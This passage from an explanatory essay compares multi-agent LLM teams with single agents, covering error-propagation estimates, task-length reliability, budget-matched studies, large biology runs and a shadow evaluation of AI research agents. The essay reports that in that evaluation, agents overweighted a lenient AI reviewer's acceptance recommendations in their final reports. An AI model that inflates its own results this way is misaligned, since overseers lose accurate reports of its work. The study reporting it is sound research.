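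All the teams ran on Qwen models, and the errors were artificial. The scores also depend on the language model that compares the runs. It agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors (0.87 out of 1), but less well on hallucinations (0.60). REPA needs measurements for a fixed arrangement of agents, about 100 per agent in the main tests. A team like Anthropic's Research may therefore be harder to model, because its coordinator decides during the run how many subagents to start and what to ask them.

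#### Estimating risk after a run

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents IE-Prop, a method that uses a finished trace to estimate the probability that each agent's output is wrong. A developer could use these estimates to decide which work to repeat or send to a person.

Its main idea is that a message from a mistaken agent doesn't always make the receiver more likely to be wrong. The receiver may accept the mistake, but it may also spot it and check more carefully. IE-Prop therefore learns two effects for every exchange: δ0 if the sender is right and δ1 if the sender is wrong. It weights them by the sender's own estimated risk, r_s, and calculates the receiver's risk as

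r = σ(b + Σ[(1 − r_s) × δ0 + r_s × δ1])

where *b* is a score based on the receiver alone, the sum covers all the senders, and σ turns the result into a probability.

Suppose a writer has a score of −1, which corresponds to a 27% risk, and repeats a subagent's claim without questioning it. If δ0 is −0.5, δ1 is +1.5 and the subagent has an 80% risk of being wrong, the adjustment is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.1. The writer's risk rises to σ(0.1), or about 52%. If the writer had rejected the claim and gone back to the source, δ1 could be negative, in which case the adjustment would lower the risk.

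Ganguly and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a method that assessed only the receiver. It reached 0.89 with its best settings on school mathematics problems, but was close to guessing on medical questions with the smallest model.

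The teams had only four agents and ran on very small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). IE-Prop also has to learn from runs in which someone has marked each agent's answer right or wrong. Marking is easy for a mathematics problem but much harder for a subagent's three-page note on a holding company.

### Reliability falls as tasks get longer

The example of 20 subagents assumed a 5% error rate for each one, but the real rate depends partly on how much work each brief contains. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses time horizons to measure how success depends on task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures length by how long a human expert needs, not by how long the model takes.

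To find the horizons, METR runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon because the probability of success on the curve falls as tasks get longer.

How much shorter depends on the slope. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and that its odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long:

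| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 25 minutes |

These figures are illustrative, and real models have different slopes. They show why a headline horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably do a day's work. To get the 5% error rate of the earlier example, the coordinator would have to limit each brief to work that takes an expert about 25 minutes.

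Short briefs reduce the risk only if the coordinator checks each note instead of accepting it as it arrives. On the same curve, a two-hour task has an 80% chance of success. If the coordinator divides it into four half-hour parts, each has a 94% chance, but the chance that all four succeed is 0.94^4, or about 78%. If the coordinator also catches and repairs 80% of the errors between parts, the chance rises to about 95%.

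METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the horizons don't show how long an agent can reliably investigate a road contract. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI abilities differ greatly between types of task. Failed tests also clearly alert an agent to an error in a program, while a note about the wrong Paul Brandt can look correct.

Even within software, the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose more steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

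In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent needs similar judgement to decide whether two documents establish a tie between an owner and an official, and no automatic test can detect a wrong decision.

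## When a team beats a single agent

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. Claude Opus 4 coordinated the team, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, and the single agent ran on Opus 4. Since the team's models were no stronger than the single agent's, the gain may have come from doing more work. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

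### Teamwork or spending

Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that a single agent with four times the tokens would have matched the team. A single agent may not be able to use that many tokens well, because its context window fills up or it stops early.

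The 90.2% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the scores behind it. If it is a relative improvement on a scale that ends at 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6% (52.6 × 1.902 ≈ 100). It could have scored far less, since a rise from 20% to 38% would also be an improvement of about 90%.

In one example, Anthropic asked both a team of agents and a single agent to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. Few questions are as easy to divide as this one, where each company's board could be looked up without knowing any other's.

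### The same limit on steps

A fairer comparison gives the single agent the same resources as the team. Kim and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations of model, team layout and test set. They limited a whole team to the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

The results for two team layouts depend heavily on the task. In a centralised team, a coordinator directs the subagents, and in an independent team, the agents never exchange findings.

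| Task | Single agent's score | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent's score. Across all layouts and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

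The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings, and a third at business operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and covered less of it.

The Minecraft tasks involved almost no work that could be divided among agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Messages between the agents used up capacity needed for planning.

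Web browsing is the task closest to an investigation, and teams gained little there. The best layout, in which all the agents could message each other, raised the score from 31.8% to 34.7%. A team designed for searching may do better. In *WebSwarm* (2026), agents can start other agents, and the system scored 17.5 percentage points higher than a single agent on the same test set. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a single agent with a bigger budget would have scored as high.

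Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes as much effort as before. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from dividing two numbers in a statistical model, 0.040 and 0.236, and the first has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could well be zero. There are also exceptions above and below 45%. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on office work, where single agents already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams lost 19.2% on command-line work, where single agents scored 34.4%. The full statistical model is more useful, since it predicted the best layout for 87% of combinations that weren't used to fit it, compared with 54% for a model based on capability alone.

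An equal limit on steps doesn't guarantee equal use of compute, and the teams in this study still took many more turns than the single agents. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which compared seven set-ups on ten test sets using GPT-4.1, had a similar problem, because set-ups with the same step limits used different numbers of calls and tokens. It found gains on some tasks and losses on others. Extra compute may explain part of the teams' gains in such studies, but it makes their losses more convincing, because the teams did worse despite using more.

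### The same number of thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models and two sets of questions. The questions required linking several facts, as in "Where was the lawyer of the owner of the road firm's parent company born?" Each team had the same limit as the single agent on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, and the agents in a team had to share that allowance.

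The averages below include two of the teams. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each agent passes a message to the next. In the debate team, two agents answer the question and criticise each other's answers, and a third gives the final answer.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
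| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams could reason usefully. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average score, though the best teams nearly caught up at the largest budgets. Individual models sometimes differed from this pattern. With 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.0% of the harder questions correctly in a debate and 41.9% alone. Asking the single agent to analyse the question at more length raised its score to 45.5%, so its short reasoning explained much of the gap.

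Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything the single agent can read, and *M* is the set of messages that a team makes from *C*, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message that leaves out Paul Brandt's middle name, for example, can't reveal more about him than the court file it came from.

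The theorem compares a team with a single agent that has all the evidence and makes perfect use of it. In an investigation, a single agent rarely meets either condition. Agents have to find the evidence first, and ten subagents may open documents that a single agent would never reach. The experiments did not test this because the agents had no search tools.

Models also use long texts imperfectly. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the text's tokens with random ones. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team when 30% were replaced, but the team was clearly better at 70%. When the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent kept its lead. This second test is closer to web search, where most of the unhelpful text is readable but irrelevant.

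The traces suggest that dividing the reasoning can hurt because the team drifts away from the question. On the harder questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. In both groups, the team considered roughly twice as many names as the single agent. Sometimes one of the extra names was the answer, but more often the team drifted. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response.

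### The same cost and the same time

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared the scores of a single agent and a main agent that could start subagents when it judged them useful, at equal cost and at equal time. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build whole programs, and scored each program by the share of hidden tests it passed. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two test sets. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification, while ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program to rebuild.

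| | NL2Repo, single | NL2Repo, team | ProgramBench, single | ProgramBench, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Score after 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Score after spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Final score | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Average cost | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| Average time in minutes | 26.6 | 19.3 | 39.3 | 40.2 |

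The teams finished 2.9 and 1.2 points higher but cost 3.8 and 3.2 times as much. For $3, the single agent was far ahead on both sets. Two newer models gave similar results on ProgramBench, with gains of 1.5 and 4.7 points, though one task accounted for 2.5 points of the larger gain. Results for individual tasks mean little here because two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average.

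Using a cheaper, weaker model for the subagents didn't solve the cost problem. The team still cost more than the single agent and scored about two points lower on both sets. Anthropic's team of research agents did well with weaker subagents, perhaps because finding a list of directors is easier than writing code that has to fit with another agent's.

The team had an early lead on NL2Repo because the benchmark's tests check each part of a program separately, so each part a subagent finishes can raise the score immediately. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so no test can pass until the main agent has connected the parts. Similarly, in an investigation, a list of the firm's contracts is useful as soon as a subagent finishes it, but the conclusion about the official has to wait until someone connects the findings.

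#### What one agent can do without a team

On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the team beat a single agent by a larger margin, 8.8 points. Lyu and colleagues then added one instruction telling the single agent to explore the working program thoroughly before writing its own. This raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, whereas the team cost 275% more. The median gain was 1.3 points for the instruction and 4.9 for the team, so the instruction helped a few tasks a lot and most tasks only slightly.

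The single agent had been stopping when its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in the study, the single agent worked longer before stopping. The instruction no longer helped, and the team's advantage fell to 2.8 points. Search agents also stop too early, so as models improve, some of a research team's advantage may disappear in the same way.

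Subagents also benefit from starting with an empty context window, but a single agent can get the same benefit by restarting. In much longer runs, Lyu and colleagues restarted a single agent every three hours with an empty conversation and only the files it had written. In all six comparisons, the restarted agent made faster progress in the first hour than an agent that continued its old conversation, though the two usually ended with similar results. A new team starting from the same files improved sooner than the restarted agent, but it didn't improve more for the same money.

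Even so, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent on one of the three tasks in these long runs, at equal cost and with both models tested. The task was to rebuild a program that displays differences between files. The single agent put nearly all its code in one file, while the team divided its code into modules. This may explain the difference, but each set-up was run only once.

### Coding tasks and research tasks

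The coding results don't carry over directly to investigations. Yuan and colleagues ran the same set-ups on two coding sets and on two sets with more separable work: the expert research reports of Deep Research Bench II and the everyday assignments of AgentIF-OneDay. All the teams could have at most four agents. These are the scores with DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Set-up | Terminal Bench 2.1 (coding) | NL2Repo (coding) | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
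|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.71 | 48.74 | 51.49 | 53.57 |
| TDAG | 71.49 | 47.37 | 54.43 | 59.94 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.27 | 44.15 | 53.44 | 65.85 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.47 | 41.04 | 48.40 | 52.67 |
| SAIGE | 75.50 | 49.23 | 55.23 | 71.80 |

Three general-purpose teams, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents, did worse than the single agent on coding. On research reports, TDAG and DynTaskMAS beat it by about two or three points, while Graph-of-Agents did worse. SAIGE, the researchers' own system, delegates more selectively. It led on the two task sets that are easier to split into separate parts and stayed close to the single agent on coding. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the systems ranked in the same order on research reports, and the single agent scored 52.75, about three points below SAIGE.

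SAIGE improved research reports at a fairly low extra cost. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SAIGE read 4% fewer tokens than the single agent but wrote nearly three times as many. At Lyu and colleagues' list prices for this model, it would have cost between 1% less and 23% more than the single agent, depending on how much of the input qualified for the lower price for repeated text. By the same calculation, TDAG would have cost 16 to 39% more than the single agent.

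On NL2Repo, the three general-purpose teams did worse than the single agent, while Lyu and colleagues' Codex team did slightly better. SAIGE was slightly ahead with DeepSeek V4 Pro and slightly behind with GPT-5.6 Luna. The two studies used different models and teams, and the Codex agent could decide how much to delegate. A small average gain or loss on coding may therefore depend more on the team's design than on the kind of task.

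### What depends on what

Yuan and colleagues explain the difference between coding and research by drawing each run as a graph. Every step is a point, and a link runs from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one. A link is a "bridge edge" if removing it would split the graph in two. A coordinator can give the two parts to different agents, because only one result has to pass between them.

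In the road case, the holding company's name is such a result. Finding it may take ten searches in the register, but the subagent that then looks for lawsuits needs only the name. Software development has fewer links of this kind, because a later step often relies on many earlier ones.

Splitting a run at a bridge edge also reduces how much the agents have to read. A model normally rereads its whole history at each step. Suppose an investigation has 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39 = 780 thousand tokens. If four agents take ten steps each, they reread 4 × 45 = 180 thousand in total. If three of them also carry a 1,000-token result from an earlier part through all ten steps, that adds 30 thousand, for a total of 210 thousand. The agents don't have to work at the same time for this saving, and in SAIGE the parent agent waits for its subagent to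 finish.

The calculation assumes that the coordinator knows the links in advance and that agents don't summarise their histories. In practice, a coordinator has to guess the links, and missing one can waste a lot of work. In one coding run, a team had to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated computer. The agent that built the program didn't receive the computer's memory layout, which another step had already established. It kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while a second agent kept requesting and testing new builds.

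Adding agents stops helping once a task has no more natural parts to divide among them. On Deep Research Bench II, SAIGE scored 51.18 with a limit of two agents, 55.23 with four and 53.74 with six. The six-agent version read 2.3 times as many tokens as the four-agent one. Scores also peaked at four agents on AgentIF-OneDay, where the average task had 2.82 bridge edges, which divide it into just under four parts. Argus, the system with an evidence graph, kept improving up to 64 subagents, but it searched for single hidden answers and directed each new search at a gap in the evidence.

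### Which leads in the road case can run together

The road case has some leads that a team can follow at once and others that must wait:

| Lead | When it can start |
|---|---|
| The firm's shareholder | At once |
| The contracts that the official awarded | At once |
| The official's relatives and their property | At once |
| The directors of the holding company | When the team knows the shareholder |
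| Whether a director is the Paul Brandt named in the deed | When the team has the deed and the list of directors |

If each lead takes 20 minutes, a single agent needs 100 minutes for all five and a team needs 60, because the leads on the shareholder, the directors and the identity check have to be done one after another. More subagents can't shorten the 60 minutes unless the coordinator finds a way to split one of those three leads.

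The identity check should go to one agent that reads both documents in full, because if two subagents split the work, neither might do the check. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar problem when a team of agents built an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to a part of the core that no agent had made available, and this caused 69 of the 76 test failures that a single agent avoided.

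The contracts pose a different problem, because the evidence may not fit in one context window. Ten years of monthly council minutes at 30,000 tokens a meeting come to 3.6 million tokens, while the largest windows hold about a million. A team could give each year to a separate subagent, which would read 360,000 tokens and return a list of contracts. A single agent could also read one year at a time, save its list to a file and start the next year with an empty window. It would probably find the same contracts, but it would take about ten times as long.

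### Better answers, wider coverage and less waiting

A team can improve an investigation by reaching a more accurate conclusion, covering more of the subject, or finishing sooner. A single score often mixes these improvements together.

Of the possible benefits of a team, more accurate conclusions have the weakest evidence once budgets are equal. Even when a team reaches better conclusions, working in parallel may not be the reason. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), language models had to plan safe routes for several moving agents. A single model that rewrote the whole plan in every answer found a safe plan in one run out of ten. When it changed one route at a time, it succeeded in nine out of ten. Much of the difficulty came from the size of each answer, so a single agent could gain a lot from smaller tasks. Working in parallel made the team faster, but it wasn't necessary for producing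 better plans.

Teams are more naturally suited to wide coverage. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) gives two reasons why a single agent struggles with broad searches: material on one item clutters its context while it works on the next, and it has to take the items one at a time. Separate subagents avoid both problems. This explanation fits Anthropic's board-member example and the higher scores of research teams on Deep Research Bench II, where a report earns credit for each requirement it meets.

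But a report that covers more also has more to check, so it will contain more mistakes unless the team uses some of its budget for checking.

Time savings can be large when the items are independent. *InfoSeeker* (2026) describes a system that collects tables of facts from the web. On 20 tasks, it took an average of 911 seconds with one worker and 162 seconds with 17. That is 5.6 times as fast with 17 times as many workers, so even this work doesn't divide perfectly. *SwarmBench* (2026), which measures such savings in actual time instead of steps, cautions that having many subagents active at once doesn't mean they are working effectively.

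In the road case, a team makes most sense if a newspaper needs findings on the contracts, the shareholder and the official's relatives by the evening. An editor with a week to spare could have one agent follow the same leads one at a time. At Anthropic's average token use, the money saved would pay for almost three more single-agent runs, and the editor could use one of them to find out which Paul Brandt owns the house.

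## What large runs and real investigations have shown

In 2026 two groups of biologists used agent teams on a very large scale for work well suited to such teams, where each of many separate items could have its own agent. One group used them to examine the effects of disabling genes in mouse brains, and the other to collect clinical trial results.

### Nearly 2,000 agents for 32 minutes

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the research institute Scripps Research reported that a team of agents had analysed an atlas of how mouse brain cells respond when a gene stops working. Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026), some of them from PerturbAI and Scripps, had presented the atlas in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*. According to the abstract, the atlas covers 1,947 disease-associated genes and more than 7.7 million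 cells.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported that the agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences. Each agent took one gene, analysed how the cells had changed and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the agents' reports into a "Reasoning Atlas", which links genes, cell changes, papers and possible mechanisms.

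Tom's Guide reported "thousands" of agents in *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. According to IT之家, PerturbAI's announcement put the number at nearly 2,000, which is consistent with one agent for each of the 1,947 genes.

The run took 32 minutes because the agents worked in parallel. If 1,947 agents had all worked for the full 32 minutes, their combined working time would have been about 1,040 hours, or 43 days. PerturbAI estimates that people would need several months to a year for the same analysis and reading, but no human team did the work for comparison. The estimate also assumes that people would take the items one after another, while a real laboratory would probably divide up the genes and skip the least promising ones.

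The agents reproduced some known results and proposed new leads. One lead concerns *DCTN1*, a gene linked to neurodegenerative disease. In the atlas data, some genes involved in making cholesterol became more active when *DCTN1* was disabled. The agents connected this with earlier papers on faulty cholesterol transport and suggested that a defect in *DCTN1* might change where cholesterol collects inside neurons. This explanation is a guess that still needs laboratory testing, and the researchers describe all such explanations as hypotheses. Their preprint (a paper released before peer review) appeared on 16 October.

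#### What the expert reviews measured

Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which report in each pair came from the team and which came from a single agent. They preferred the team's report in 75% of the reviews and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called 8.3% a tie.

These percentages fit three verdicts per pair, with 45 for the team, 10 for the single agent and 5 ties. They can't come from one verdict per pair, because 16.7% of 20 isn't a whole number. Sixty verdicts on 20 pairs are weaker evidence than verdicts on 60 different pairs, since experts who read the same two reports will often agree. If the sample were effectively 20, the true preference for the team could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. The experts therefore probably did prefer the team's reports, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

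The experts judged how new the explanations were, how well the evidence supported them and how much they deserved follow-up, and also reported how confident they felt. They could tell whether the cholesterol explanation was new and fitted the literature, but only an experiment can show whether it is true. A false explanation might even get a high mark for novelty if nobody has thought of it before.

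In the largest test, the team cited more than 700 papers and the single agent cited 11. This is good evidence that the team covered more literature, but it doesn't show whether the papers support the claims attached to them. The count may also be a poor measure of depth, since 700 papers would be only about one for every three genes if the test included all 1,947. Part of the gap may come from the team doing more work rather than from teamwork, as in Anthropic's comparison of a team with a single agent.

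A comparison could separate these effects by starting a new single agent for each gene. *An atlas of transcription factor cooperation* uses this design for 50 findings about how proteins switch genes on and off. Each finding goes to a new single agent with the same data and starting prompt as the team. When the items are independent, a team is little more than many single agents plus a way to combine their reports, and this test shows whether the extra coordination is worthwhile.

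#### When agents choose their own methods

Results for two genes are comparable only if the agents analysed both in the same way. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents each planned a new analysis of the same published study of gene activity in a bacterium. Ten agents each ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The plans involved eight decisions in sequence, such as which reference genome to use, and the agents produced 18 different workflows. Only one of the 30 plans matched the workflow in the published study.

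Several workflows can be sound, so the variety doesn't mean that 29 plans were wrong. But five of the eight decisions can change the results, and the agents combined those five in 11 different ways.

This matters for another lead from the mouse brain. *Tsc1* and *Tsc2* work together to control cell growth, yet in some neurons disabling *Tsc2* affected genes for communication between neurons much more than disabling *Tsc1* did. If the two agents had used different statistical methods, the methods, not the genes, could have caused the difference. Developers can rule this out by making every agent run the same analysis program and leaving only the interpretation to the agent.

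### One agent for each of 37,075 clinical trials

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents organised like a drug company. A coordinator called the Chief Scientific Officer delegates parts of each question to agents that specialise in areas such as genetics or clinical data. The Stanford University study appeared in *Science* in September 2026.

In its largest task, the team studied 55,984 clinical trials to find out what successful drugs have in common. It started 37,075 agents and gave each a single trial. Spider's Web's *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, describes what each agent did:

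1. It looked up the trial in ClinicalTrials.gov, the official registry.
2. If the registry had no result, it searched for a scientific paper.
3. If it still lacked information, it looked further. Some results appear only in company announcements or regulators' documents.
4. It worked out whether the trial had achieved its goal, collected the side effects and entered everything in a standard format.

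The agents finished in about six hours. The researchers calculated that one agent would have needed 1,839 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 37,075 trials. The team was therefore roughly 300 times as fast as one agent, so probably only about 300 agents were working at once, on average.

#### How far errors in the table matter

The order of the sources gives some protection against mistakes, because an agent turns to less official documents only when the registry doesn't provide enough information. According to Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* website, the team also has a reviewer agent that evaluates methods and claims, and asks for more analysis if the evidence is incomplete. Such a reviewer is better able to question a conclusion than to notice one wrong entry among 37,075. The most direct test of the entries is for people to read a random sample of the trials and compare their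 own results with the agents'.

Three minutes is enough to copy a clear result, but some trials are harder to classify. A company may stop a trial for lack of money, or announce a failure in encouraging words. The effect of such mistakes depends on whether they fall evenly. Suppose that trials of drugs with a certain property really succeed 56% of the time and trials of other drugs 40% of the time:

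| Mistakes in the table | Recorded success, drugs with the property | Recorded success, other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 40.0% | 1.40 |
| A random 10% of all outcomes reversed | 54.8% | 42.0% | 1.30 |
| 10% of failures recorded as successes, only for drugs with the property | 60.4% | 40.0% | 1.51 |

Random mistakes make a real difference between the groups look smaller, while mistakes that favor one group can exaggerate it. If both groups really succeeded 40% of the time, the agents would have to record 27% of one group's failures as successes, and make no such mistakes in the other group, for the recorded success rates to have a ratio of 1.4. A modest error rate in the table is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of this size by itself.

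#### What the trials had in common

The analysis found that drugs acting on genes that are active mainly in particular types of cell were 40% more likely to move from Phase I, the first stage of testing in people, to Phase II. They were also 48% more likely to reach the market and had 32% lower rates of adverse events, meaning harmful effects recorded during a trial. These percentages are relative, so "40% more likely" could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 10% to 14%.

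These patterns in past trials don't prove that choosing a more specific gene makes a drug succeed, and even a perfect table of outcomes couldn't prove it. Companies might know more about the diseases that involve such genes, and that knowledge could be the real reason for the success.

Agents still find it hard to tell causes from associations. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests them on simulated collections of health data, each with 54,000 invented participants. The researchers built the causes of disease into every simulation, so they know the right answers. In 540 runs with nine agents, the best two, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 39.98 and 35.38 out of 100. The score also covers other skills, such as recognising bias in the data and judging whether a drug should raise or lower a molecule's activity. Stanford's team wasn't tested, but the results show that agents can look much less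 impressive when their answers can be checked against known ones.

#### A prediction that seemed to come true

The Stanford team also proposed a lung cancer treatment that would use an antibody to find cells carrying a protein called B7-H3 and deliver a toxic drug to them. The agents used only information from before January 2025. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that an established drug company independently arrived at the same broad strategy in August 2025, and that its therapy later received a "breakthrough" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Stanford researchers regard this as independent validation.

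The match is encouraging, but the model may have learned the idea in training. The agency grants this designation based on early results in patients, so the company had probably been working on the therapy for a long time, and earlier papers or trial registrations may have mentioned the idea before the January cut-off. One match is also not enough to estimate how often the team is right, because that depends on how many of its other proposals fail. The researchers plan to measure this by testing more of the team's proposed targets in the laboratory.

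### A question that nobody had divided

In both runs, people chose a task made up of separate items. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions where even the method was open. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was finished but not yet public, then had the original researchers grade the agent's paper. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

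The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and access to the web. It could also start subagents.

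The agents did all the engineering without human help. They ran hundreds of hours of experiments on specialised processors, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. It also rechecked a surprising result that seemed to overturn its conclusion and found a statistical error. The original researchers were impressed by the literature reviews and saw that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Even so, they rejected both papers:

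| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The main problem was poor judgement about evidence. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". In the road case, an agent would make the same mistake if it searched three databases for a tie between the owner and the official, found nothing and reported that no tie existed.

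#### Time and money left unused

The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first and settled on it without testing the other two. Kirgis and colleagues had expected something like this from their pilot runs, so they had told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours. However, a subagent could lift this restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient.

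Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They could have tested several methods at once but did not, so more subagents probably would not have helped.

Both agents also received plenty of criticism. Each could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished document, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its objections were to the data and methods, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight in their final reports.

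The AI reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. An agent that treats a badly chosen dataset and an unclear sentence as equally important may spend its time on the sentence. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the AI reviews were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

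#### How much two rejections prove

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the agents' papers weren't borderline, and the graders gave detailed reasons.

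Despite the phrase "without human help", people repaired a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and asked for a clearer rewrite. The extra time and the rewrite should have made acceptance more likely, so they make the negative result more convincing.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. Before the experiments, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the probability that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

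### From laboratories to investigations of people

Stanford's method would suit some work by journalists and financial crime analysts. Suppose a newspaper extends the road case from one firm to all 10,000 contracts a region has awarded. For each contract, one agent could look up the firm in the company register, check council minutes and news stories if necessary, and fill in a standard form. At three minutes per contract, a single agent would need 500 hours, while 300 agents working at once would need less than two hours.

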